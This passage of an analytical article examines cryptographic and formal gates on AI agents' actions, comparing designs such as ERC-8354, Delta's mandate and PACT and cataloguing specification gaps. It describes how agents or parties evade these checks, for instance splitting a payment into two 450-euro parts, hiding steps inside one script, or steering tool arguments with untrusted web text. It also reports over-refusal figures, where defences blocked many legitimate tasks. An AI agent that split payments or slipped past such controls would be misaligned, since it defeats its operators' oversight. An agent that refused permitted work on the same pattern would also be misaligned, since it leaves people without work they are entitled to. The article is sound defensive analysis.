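- running the language model that extracts the values

The first would be enough to confirm a "SAT" answer, since anyone can check it by substituting the values. It would show that 400 is at most 500, but not that 400 was the amount in the request. The second is plausible because Benno and colleagues mention "Automated Reasoning models" as a use of Jolt Atlas. The proof could be valid even if such a model's prediction was wrong. The third is unlikely for a large model. The paper's benchmarks include GPT-2, which has 125 million parameters, and companies use far larger models for this kind of translation. A customer should therefore assume that the proof covers neither the solver's run nor the extraction, unless ICME's definition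 of the proved statement shows otherwise.

The paper cites an accuracy of over 99 per cent for guardrails of this type, and the launch post claims protection in "over 99.9% of edge cases". Both figures come from ICME, not from an independent test. They are of little use without the number of correct actions blocked, as ARc's results showed.

If the payment goes out on the solver's verdict alone, the proof comes too late to stop it. Drio lists a verification tool that, according to ICME, returns a result in under a second, but it runs on ICME's server and can check each proof only once. If the bank uses that check, an auditor needs the proof itself and separate software to verify it again.

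### ERC-8354: a hidden policy and a single-use verdict

An ERC is a proposed standard for applications on the Ethereum blockchain. Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad (2026) drafted *ERC-8354* in July 2026 for policies that have to stay secret. Their example is a card network's fraud rules, which would show fraudsters what to avoid if the network published them.

Suppose Acme accepts a digital euro on Ethereum. The company writes its rules, which the agent never sees, and registers only a hash of them. When the agent proposes the payment, the company evaluates the rules on its own computer and produces a proof. A program on the blockchain, the *guard*, verifies the proof, and another program makes the payment.

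The public part of the proof is a *verdict*. It specifies the agent, the company, the policy version, the action, an expiry time and the only address that may use the verdict (the *executor*). A single-use number, the *nullifier*, prevents replay. The verdict also distinguishes between an action that a rule forbids, one that no rule permits and one that the company could not evaluate. An agent's operator would handle these differently, for example by retrying only in the last case.

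The draft specifies exactly what the proved computation must establish:

1. The hidden rules match the hash registered for this policy version.
2. The details of the action match the hash in the verdict.
3. Evaluating the rules on the action and the agent's context gives the stated decision.
4. The nullifier follows from the company, the agent and the action by a fixed formula.

The third point leaves a gap for the payment rule. The day's total is part of the context, but no field of the verdict commits to the context. The company could evaluate the payment with t = 0 even if the agent had already spent 1,400 euros, and the proof would still verify. Fatonie and colleagues leave spending quotas to another proposed standard, ERC-8312, so a daily limit would need both standards.

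The draft handles execution better. The program that makes the payment computes the action's hash itself, from the call it is about to make, and compares it with the verdict. It then has the guard verify the proof and mark the verdict as used, and makes the call in the same transaction. If any step fails, the blockchain undoes them all. This ensures that the executed payment is the one that was permitted, but it only works for actions on the blockchain, not for ordinary bank transfers.

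Fatonie and colleagues require the proved program to be an interpreter that reads the rules as data. The company can then change its rules every week without replacing the verification key, but proofs take longer than they would with a circuit built for one policy. Prezta, by contrast, compiles each policy into a program with its own identifier. Fatonie and colleagues acknowledge that a valid proof doesn't show that the interpreter follows the policy language correctly. An interpreter that ignores the rules and permits everything would also produce valid proofs. The company can also replace the interpreter later, so they advise others to treat an unannounced replacement like a revocation.

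The working code does much less than the draft describes. Fatonie and colleagues report in their log of 5 August 2026 that it proves a fixed circuit for a list of permitted actions, and that the interpreter exists only as a sketch. Each entry on the list is the hash of one exact action, including the amount and a sequence number. To permit the payment to Acme, the company would have to list that exact payment in advance, because the circuit cannot evaluate a rule such as "at most 500 euros". At that point, a real proof had passed through the guard and 24 tests covered the code, but nobody had audited it.

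An auditor can check a past decision if the company discloses its rules, because their hash must match the registered one. For this reason, the draft leaves random data out of the hash by default, but companies must add some if their policies are simple enough to guess. Fatonie and colleagues call a company that will not disclose its rules to anyone "unaccountable". Without any disclosure, the company chooses the rules, the interpreter and the facts, so the proof shows little more than that it applied some rules consistently.

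Permitted payments are public on the blockchain, so observers can collect them and try to infer the secret rules. The time taken to generate a proof might also reveal which part of the policy applied, and the log lists this possible leak as unresolved. After a policy change, proofs under the old version remain valid for a period that the company sets. If that period is an hour, a supplier removed from the list could still receive payments during that hour, unless the company revokes its whole registration.

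### Delta's mandate: a proof about extracted evidence

Delta offers a service called mandate to platforms whose agents shop for users. Delta describes the project as a closed alpha. An agent drafts the policy as a *template* that defines the limits the user will set, the facts to extract from an offer (the *evidence*) and the constraints on both. Delta's software compiles the template and identifies it by a hash. The user then signs a set of limits, or the platform signs on the user's behalf. If the platform signs, the signature doesn't show that the user agreed.

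In Delta's example, the user wants a pullover for at most 5,000 cents. The agent submits a product link, the service extracts a price of 4,200 cents, and the prover shows that the offer satisfies the limits. The payment to Acme would work the same way. The limits would be 500 and 1,500 euros, and the evidence would be the supplier, the amount and the day's total. Delta's *Orchestrator API* also accepts signatures from several people with a threshold, which could represent a manager's approval.

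Delta's *Architecture* describes an evaluator that runs inside the zkVM SP1. The proof shows that the evaluator accepted one particular combination of template, limits and evidence. The design uses no SMT solver, because every value is known. The proof doesn't cover the compiler, the extraction of evidence or the agent that drafts the template. The evaluator doesn't check the user's signature, so the verifier does that separately.

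The proof also doesn't cover the link to the product. Delta's *System architecture & flow* lists the proof's inputs as the limits, the evidence and the template. The agent's proposal is in the same bundle as the proof, but it isn't one of these inputs. According to Delta's *Proofs*, the verifier checks that the proof is valid and the signature is correct. A dishonest prover could therefore replace the link to the pullover with a link to another product, and the bundle would pass both checks.

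The evidence has to come from a source that the agent can't alter. In an earlier version of the design, the platform's server extracted it. Delta now runs an extraction engine for shops that publish structured product data. The agent submits only a product identifier, and the engine gets the price from the catalogue, so the agent can't misreport it. Delta plans to add support for free text from the open web, which is much harder to extract from. It describes the verification as equally rigorous for every source, which is true of the evaluation, but a proof based on a wrong price would still be valid.

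Delta states that the proof doesn't reveal the private details of the user's limits. Yet the bundle contains the signed limits and the evidence themselves, so anyone who receives all of it can read them. A recipient who also has the template could rerun the evaluation, which for the pullover means comparing 4,200 with 5,000. The recipient would need the proof to check the result if the bundle contained only commitments, or if the platform kept the template secret.

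The process ends with a message of success or failure. Delta's documentation describes no step that ties the purchase to the proof, so it is up to the platform to buy the same product at the same price. Delta's public demonstration uses Shopify's catalogue and, by Delta's account, catches a deliberately dishonest agent. Such a demonstration doesn't measure how often extraction goes wrong.

### Two other designs

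OpenMatter's *Enforcing Policy with a Circuit* (2026) describes QuantumGuard, a product that compiles a policy into a program for a zkVM and requires a STARK for every action. The policy can restrict destinations, ban patterns in outgoing data, mask passwords and keep each agent within its customer's session.

OpenMatter argues that this moves enforcement "out of the runtime and into the math". But a gateway still has to block any action that arrives without a proof, and a compromised gateway could let it through. The company also claims that the system never blocks legitimate work, because every compliant action has a proof. That follows only if the policy permits all legitimate work and the proof is ready in time, and OpenMatter's post includes no proving times.

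The certificate hides the destination, the tool and the data sent. This protects the customer, but an auditor who finds the payment to Acme in the ledger can't match it to a certificate unless the certificate includes a commitment to the payment. OpenMatter doesn't mention such a commitment.

AgentProof, a small proof of concept by a developer who publishes as dvelton, uses Groth16 to show that a log of an agent's actions complies with a hidden policy. dvelton lists what the proof does not cover, including the model's reasoning, its prompt and whether the agent ran the policy at all. A hash fixes the log but doesn't show that it was complete. If the payment to Acme was missing from the start, the proof would still verify. The setup is a test version that dvelton warns against using in production.

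### Coverage by stage

In this table, "trusted" means that someone has to perform the stage correctly and the proof wouldn't reveal a mistake. "Unaddressed" means that the developers describe no mechanism for the stage.

| System | Translation | Facts | Evaluation | Binding to the request | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreFlight | Trusted | Trusted; extracted from the agent's description | Proof offered, but the exact computation is unclear | Unaddressed | Unaddressed |
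| ERC-8354, as drafted | Trusted | Action proved; context trusted | Proved for the registered interpreter | Proved | Trusted; a public program on the blockchain enforces it |
| ERC-8354, working code | Trusted | Only the action matters | Proved for a list of exact actions | Proved | Trusted, as above |
| Delta's mandate | Trusted | Trusted | Proved | Limits and evidence proved; product link trusted | Unaddressed |
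| QuantumGuard (company's claims) | Trusted | Trusted | Proved | Session proved; match to the executed action unaddressed | Trusted gateway |
| AgentProof | Trusted | Trusted log | Proved | Policy and log proved | Unaddressed |

Nobody in this group proves the translation from English, and only ERC-8354 ties the proof to the call that the executing program makes. A buyer can locate the gaps in a similar product with a few questions:

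- Which program or circuit does the verification key identify, and can an outsider rebuild that key from the source code?
- Do the checked values come from the tool call itself or from a description that the agent wrote?
- Who supplies facts such as the day's total, and does the public statement commit to them?
- What happens when a value is missing?
- Does the action wait for the proof?
- Does the program that executes the action compare it with the proof?
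- Can the recipient verify the proof with its own software, or would it be simpler to rerun the check?

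## Specification errors that a valid proof does not reveal

A buyer could get good answers to all these questions and still pay a bill the company doesn't owe, because the facts may be false or the policy may lack a condition. Solver queries and mutation tests find some of these errors in advance, but others appear only when the gate is used with real invoices, tools and people who have their own interests.

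### False facts

Suppose the company changes the payment rule to also require that the goods have arrived. The agent reads a delivery note in an email, a model extracts "delivered: yes", and the gate evaluates the rule with that value. If the sender forged the note, the company pays for goods that never came. The proof is still valid, because the recorded value satisfies the condition.

The gate can use a trusted lookup instead of the email, checking in the warehouse system whether anyone booked the goods in, just as it gets the day's total from the ledger. If only an outside company, such as the carrier, knows the fact, that company can sign the data, and the gate can check that the carrier issued the note and that nobody altered it. As with the authenticated hotel confirmation, though, the signature shows only where the data came from, and the carrier doesn't know whether the parcel contained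 the right parts.

Agents also work with untrusted data, such as web pages and incoming mail. Provenance tracking records where each value came from and limits what untrusted values can be used for. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PACT, a monitor that assigns a role to each argument of a tool. If a user asks the agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the boss, the page may determine the body of the email but not the recipient. When the agent combines several values, PACT records all their sources and gives the result the trust level of the least trusted one, so untrusted text can't gain trust by passing through several tools. Without this tracking across steps, PACT's security score in a controlled test fell from 100 to 80 per cent.

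Fan and colleagues compared PACT with two rules that accept or refuse a whole call, modelled on the earlier systems CaMeL and FIDES. They reported results for 17 test cases, nine legitimate calls and eight attacks. The CaMeL-style rule stopped every attack but refused six legitimate calls. The FIDES-style rule refused three legitimate calls and missed five attacks. PACT made no mistakes, but the researchers supplied the correct provenance of every value for this test.

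In real use, software has to infer the provenance. On 20 real tools, PACT's automatic method identified the provenance correctly in 77.4 per cent of cases and the argument's role in 87.1 per cent. Better inference would still not catch an inflated invoice. PACT could require the bank account to come from the supplier list, but the amount has to come from the invoice. If a listed supplier bills 480 euros for work worth 300, provenance tracking correctly shows that the amount came from the supplier.

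Accurate facts can also mislead. In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) construct an example in which an insurance application is summarised several times before an underwriter reads it. The application reports a loss of $180,000 that is "under investigation", but a later summary keeps the exact figure and omits the investigation. Only one of the five facts that mattered reaches the underwriter, who accepts an application that would have gone to closer review based on the original file.

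Each summary is faithful to the one before it, so signing each of them would not help. Kurady and colleagues instead propose keeping the original file and deriving the decision from it again. They acknowledge that this can take almost as much work as deciding without automation. A manager who approves a payment based on an agent's two-line summary is in the same position as the underwriter.

### Permitted steps that add up

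An agent can still avoid the manager's approval by paying a 900-euro invoice as 450 and 450. To prevent this, the rule has to take earlier payments into account. Let p be the sum already paid on the same invoice, and replace the last bracket with

(p + a ≤ 500 ∨ m)

The first payment of 450 euros passes because p is 0. For the second, p is 450 and the sum is 900, so the agent needs approval. By then the company has paid half the invoice without approval. Testing the invoice's full value would also stop the first payment, but a supplier who knows the limit can get around that test by sending two invoices for 450 euros each.

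To catch those split payments, p could cover everything paid to the supplier in the past 30 days. Two unrelated orders of 300 euros would then also need a manager's approval. Each wider definition catches more split payments but also delays more ordinary ones. Even the widest definition misses payments split between two names used by the same supplier, and Kurady and colleagues list such divided identities among the problems that better record-keeping can't solve.

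Kurady and colleagues also describe a case in which the limit applies to a total that is still growing. An insurer must refer an applicant to a manager if losses over the past five years exceed $250,000. The gate checks a total of $210,000 and lets the application through. A later document adds $75,000, which brings the total to $285,000, but the step that updates the total does not apply the rule, and the gate does not run again. Repeating the check just before the insurer commits itself solves this case.

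*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) formalises the general problem that a gate that checks each action in isolation can't determine whether a whole run is acceptable. The paper's claim that all known practical mechanisms work this way is too sweeping. *Soteria*'s monitor keeps a log of earlier calls, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which builds a graph of the messages, tool results and approvals that influenced each action. FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a language of facts and if-then rules. A Datalog rule can refer to itself, so one rule can follow influence through any number of agents.

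Such rules need more stored data. The daily limit needs one number, a limit per invoice needs one number for each open invoice, and a 30-day limit needs a dated list of payments. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for AI agents, tracks rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals, including payments in progress. FORGE has to store its whole graph.

For a simple budget, a chain of hashes can replace the ledger. In *MAGIQ* (2026), an agent with a budget of n messages hashes a random value n times and publishes the final result. It then reveals the earlier values in reverse order, one per message, and the recipient checks each with a single hash. After n messages, the agent has no values left to reveal. The same idea could enforce the payment rule's daily limit at a single bank, with a chain of 1,500 values worth one euro each. To pay 400 euros, the agent would reveal the value 400 places further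 back, and the bank would hash it 400 times to check it.

If outsiders need a cryptographic proof about the history, the circuit grows with the length of that history. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) deals with the same problem for writing sessions, where checking one step of a SHA-256 hash chain would take about 25,000 constraints. At that rate, a chain of 1,000 payments would take 25 million, compared with about 20,000 for the earlier transaction circuit, which checks a threshold and a blacklist. The paper's system keeps the chain outside the circuit and links to it with Poseidon, a hash function that takes far fewer constraints, but it still needs 23.4 seconds to prove a one-hour session. In *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, a process of 30 activities took 466 seconds with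 a zkVM, compared with 1.9 seconds without proofs.

*INTCC* (2026) reduces this work with trusted hardware. An attested program records the run and certifies that the record is accurate, so the zero-knowledge proof only has to show that the record complies with the policy. Outsiders don't see the record, but they have to trust the hardware.

### Tool models that differ from the tool

Spending rules depend on each tool behaving as modelled. The payment tool transfers the amount once in the model, but the real tool may repeat a request after a timeout and pay twice.

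*Token Budgets* (2026) shows how a correct proof can depend on such a model. The paper catalogues 63 incidents in which agents exceeded their budgets, and its remedy is to reserve money before each call, as the Airlock's ledger does. It describes the proof that these reservations stay within the budget as "integer bookkeeping". However, actual spending stays within the budget only if the price used to calculate each reservation is at least the provider's real price. Suppose the budget is 100 euros and each of 100 calls reserves one euro. If the provider raises its price by 20% and nobody updates the figure, the agent spends 120 euros, even though the theorem about reservations is still true.

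The *Token Budgets* specification passed checks in several formal tools, but the paper cautions that these checks show only that it is consistent and do not count as independent evidence. All of the tools would accept the same outdated price.

A model can also be too coarse. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that if an agent writes a script and runs it as one step, the gate can't detect violations inside the script unless the execution environment splits it into smaller steps. One script could contain both payments of 450 euros. The blog post *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?* describes an agent that retrieves personal data and passes it to a second agent, which can write to a public channel. Neither agent is faulty on its own, but the second doesn't know what kind of data it is handling. The post proposes searching a graph of agents, tools and permissions for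 dangerous paths whenever the system changes, but this search finds only patterns already known to be dangerous.

The best general evidence comes from studies of older software, cited by Ciliberto and colleagues, that traced failures of formally verified systems to their specifications and their interactions with unverified components. An operator can look for mismatches between the formal model and the tool's actual behaviour, first in a test account and later by reconciling payments with bank statements, though a bank statement reveals a double payment only after the money has gone. Ciliberto and colleagues also propose keeping a record of assumptions so that the parties can tell which proofs to review when a provider changes its service, but the parties still have to learn of the change.

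### Terms that resist definition

A handbook may allow an agent to book a "suitable" hotel or pay "reasonable" expenses. Operators often have a language model judge such terms and then treat its verdict as a fact, r. The position of r in the rule determines how much harm a wrong verdict can do. In the bracket

(a ≤ 500 ∨ m ∨ r)

a supplier who convinces the model that a payment is reasonable removes the need for a manager. If the company instead adds r to the rule with "and", a deceived model can let through only payments that every other condition already permits.

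Kurady and colleagues illustrate another difficulty using the example of an insurer that must escalate any application with three or more "material exceptions". An application arrives with four. One program finds that two addresses refer to the same property, a second removes a loss as a duplicate, and a third classes a discrepancy in floor area as immaterial. The gate then counts only one exception, so it doesn't escalate the application.

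Kurady and colleagues consider this a violation because the programs together made a decision that none of them had the authority to make. But by their own definition, correcting a plain error does not count as an exception. If the first two removals were such corrections, only two exceptions remained and the policy never required escalation. A detector therefore has to judge whether a removal is a correction, just as the programs it checks do. Kurady and colleagues acknowledge that if both rely on language models that reason alike, the detector may make the same mistake.

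The company could replace "reasonable" with a measure, such as a hotel price of at most 150 euros a night. A circuit can check that easily, but an agent can satisfy it with a cheap hotel an hour by taxi from the meeting. Ciliberto and colleagues cite Goodhart's law here, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it.

The company can also send borderline cases to a person. If the model also decides which cases are borderline, a persuasive supplier can make a doubtful payment look clear. Having someone review a random sample of the "clear" cases reduces this risk, though the company will usually have paid by the time the reviewer finds a mistake.

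### Outdated policies and interested changes

A policy can become wrong even if nobody edits it. If a dishonest owner buys a listed supplier, the payment rule permits the same payments as before, and every proof still refers to the current version of the policy. An expiry date on each entry in the supplier list would require someone to review it again, but an employee with 300 entries to renew may approve them all without checking.

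Other policy changes are deliberate. A purchasing manager could add a friend's company to the supplier list on Monday, let the agent pay it, and remove it on Tuesday. Each proof would be valid for the policy in force that day. *AESP* requires human authorisation, in some cases with a biometric check, for any change that broadens an agent's permissions. This stops an agent from widening its own authority, but not a manager who also authorises changes, so the company needs approval from someone with nothing to gain.

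A solver that compares two versions of a rule can miss a broader policy, because the supplier list is data and not part of the rule. Adding the friend's company to the list leaves the formula unchanged, so the solver finds no difference unless the query includes both the old and new lists. A narrower policy can also serve a private interest. The manager could remove the friend's main competitor from the list, and a safeguard against broader permissions would not catch that.

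*AESP* allows an action if any active policy permits it, so a stricter policy cannot block what a looser one allows. If the company adds an emergency policy with a limit of 1,000 euros and forgets to end it, the ordinary limit of 500 euros has no effect. By design, the human principal is responsible for avoiding policies that are too broad.

When two parties write a policy together, either may propose a clause that is consistent with the rest but unexpectedly favours that party. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the final agreement as a whole. Gabbay wants operators to record policy versions and verifier settings for later accountability. If the record also included the supplier lists, an auditor could see the supplier that was listed for a single day.

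### Secret policies and the people they affect

Companies have good reasons to keep some policies secret. People who know a policy can exploit it, as with the card network's fraud rules. For example, a supplier who has heard of the 500-euro limit can bill 490 euros. Records of an agent's work can also reveal how a business operates, so *INTCC* hides them.

The people a secret policy is meant to protect can't check it. Anyone who reads the original payment rule might notice that it permits negative amounts, or that two payments of 450 euros avoid the manager. If the rule is secret, only the company's staff and advisers could notice. A supplier that the policy wrongly excludes can't tell whether the exclusion was a mistake. Ciliberto and colleagues also warn that an agreement may serve its parties while harming others, who would find the harm harder to detect if they never saw the terms.

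With the method of Berrang and colleagues, outsiders can review the public properties, but not the behaviour that those properties leave open. For the payment rule, the company could go further by publishing the form of the rule and hiding only its contents:

(s ∈ L) ∧ (a ≥ 1) ∧ (t + a ≤ y) ∧ (a ≤ x ∨ m)

It would commit to the list L and the limits x and y. A reviewer could find a misplaced bracket or a missing lower bound without learning the limits, and a supplier would have to guess how small to make its invoices.

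This compromise fails if the conditions themselves are sensitive, as in fraud detection. In that case, an independent reviewer could read the policy in confidence and publish the commitment to the version examined, so that others can check that later proofs refer to that version. The people affected would have to trust the reviewer. For ordinary payments, keeping limits and lists secret is much easier to justify than keeping the rule's structure secret.

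### How much legitimate work a gate refuses

Most of these remedies add conditions, and each condition can block legitimate work. Fan and colleagues measured this effect on AgentDojo, using 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attacks. CaMeL and PACT both stopped every attack for the three models in the table.

| Model | Tasks completed without a defence | With PACT | With CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without a defence |
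|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 46.4% | 30.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 42.3% | 28.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 38.1% | 29.9% | 3.7% |

With GPT-4o-mini, PACT and CaMeL prevented the same three attacks, but the agent completed 13 fewer tasks with PACT and 28 fewer with CaMeL. Whether either defence is worth using depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they would do. The paper also covers two other models, but its text and its table give different security figures for them.

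Imprecise rules cause much of the wrongful refusal of legitimate actions. In a test with correct provenance supplied, a version of PACT that treated each call as a single unit allowed only 8.3 per cent of legitimate actions. Setting one threshold for all of a tool's arguments raised this to 58.3 per cent, and giving arguments separate roles raised it to 100 per cent. All three versions stopped every attack. An operator whose policy wrongly refuses too many actions may therefore be able to refine it without making it less safe.

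In a seven-day trial, PACT blocked all 13 attacks and refused none of 267 legitimate calls. A true rate of about one wrong refusal per 100 calls could still have produced that result, and an agent that makes 100 calls a day would then face about one wrong refusal a day.

Several policies can also block an action that none of them would block alone. The design in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives each policy j an estimated probability πⱼ that an action violates it, and combines these as

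v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₖ)

If ten policies each give 5 per cent, v is about 40 per cent, so a gate that refuses anything above 30 per cent would block the action. The paper recommends testing policies together on realistic runs, which takes a lot of resources.

If the policy keeps blocking legitimate actions, staff will ask for exceptions. If a manager has to approve 40 harmless payments a day, m may soon mean only that the manager clicked a button. Kurady and colleagues cite studies in which reviewers relied too heavily on automated recommendations. An exception that covers one payment and then expires does less damage than a broad emergency policy. The company should also count exceptions, because a rule that needs one every day probably doesn't express what the company wants.

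### Can better specifications close the gap?

*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), a programme for AI safety based on mathematical proof, proposes a library of safety specifications that different projects could combine and reuse. Adversarial testing would keep improving the entries, and researchers would study how to establish that a specification is complete. Ciliberto and colleagues similarly hope that reviewed templates could be reused, because many contracts concern recurring operations such as payments, bookings and access to documents. They also suggest "formalizer agents" that would draft clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for outcomes that satisfy the clauses but the parties don't want.

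The argument is strongest for narrow actions such as payments, which thousands of companies make with the same few fields. If someone discovers that a rule permits negative amounts, correcting a shared template can fix the rule for all of them. A specification that permits only listed requests also stops unforeseen attacks, provided they lead to a request outside the list.

Gabbay writes that the gap between a formal predicate and real requirements "cannot be closed by mathematics, logic or cryptography alone". He treats the gap as a matter for governance, visibility and risk management. In the online discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's proposal, a participant with experience in cryptography said that cryptographers took decades to define much simpler concepts.

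One project proposed in the same discussion was a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. A sceptic bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that nobody would achieve this on the agreed schedule, and the participants began to discuss what counts as picking a lock. One argued that this definition was a large part of the difficulty, because any specification has unanticipated holes. The same participant wanted a trusted arbiter to judge whether the chosen definition was adequate. The two sides agreed on an arbiter, and so relied on human judgement to fill the gaps in their own agreement. The supporter later put the chance of success below 10 per cent because no relevant project had started, which is weak evidence about whether such a specification is possible.

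Economists study this problem as *incomplete contracting*. People can't foresee and describe every circumstance, so courts and customs settle what a contract leaves open. Ciliberto and colleagues cite Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who applied the idea to AI alignment in 2019. A human clerk given the payment rule will probably know not to pay for goods that never arrived, even if the rule doesn't mention delivery. A gate enforces only the written conditions, and an agent can search for gaps in them.

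The two positions overlap. Gabbay also plans templates for common agent actions, and Ciliberto and colleagues accept that institutions must decide which agreements to allow. They disagree about how many errors remain once a good template exists. A template for payments could settle the lower bound, the brackets and the running total, but a company would still have to decide how to group payments when looking for splits and which suppliers to trust.

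An experiment could measure the specification errors that remain. Ciliberto and colleagues call for adversarial examples that separate intended outcomes from merely compliant ones, and for reporting completed work alongside violations so that a gate that refuses everything doesn't score well. In such an experiment, specialists could publish templates for, say, 20 common actions. Staff at several companies would then label requests as wanted or unwanted and hide the labels from the specialists. Some requests would come from ordinary business, and others from testers paid to find requests that the templates permit but the staff would refuse. After each round, the specialists would repair the templates and try them at new companies.

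The case for reusable specifications would be strong if the testers soon found almost no errors and each new company had to supply only its own limits and lists. The case for governance would be stronger if every round revealed as many errors as the last, or if every company needed its own conditions. If two managers at one company labelled 8 per cent of requests differently, no formula could match both managers, and the company would first have to decide what it wanted.

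The ordinary requests could also bound the error rate. If the templates decided 3,000 randomly chosen requests without a mistake, the true rate would probably be below 0.1 per cent. The testers' requests can't do this because they aren't a random sample. Ciliberto and colleagues have not run their proposed evaluation. The nearest measurement so far is AutoCedar's comparison with known correct policies, which did not test unstated intentions.
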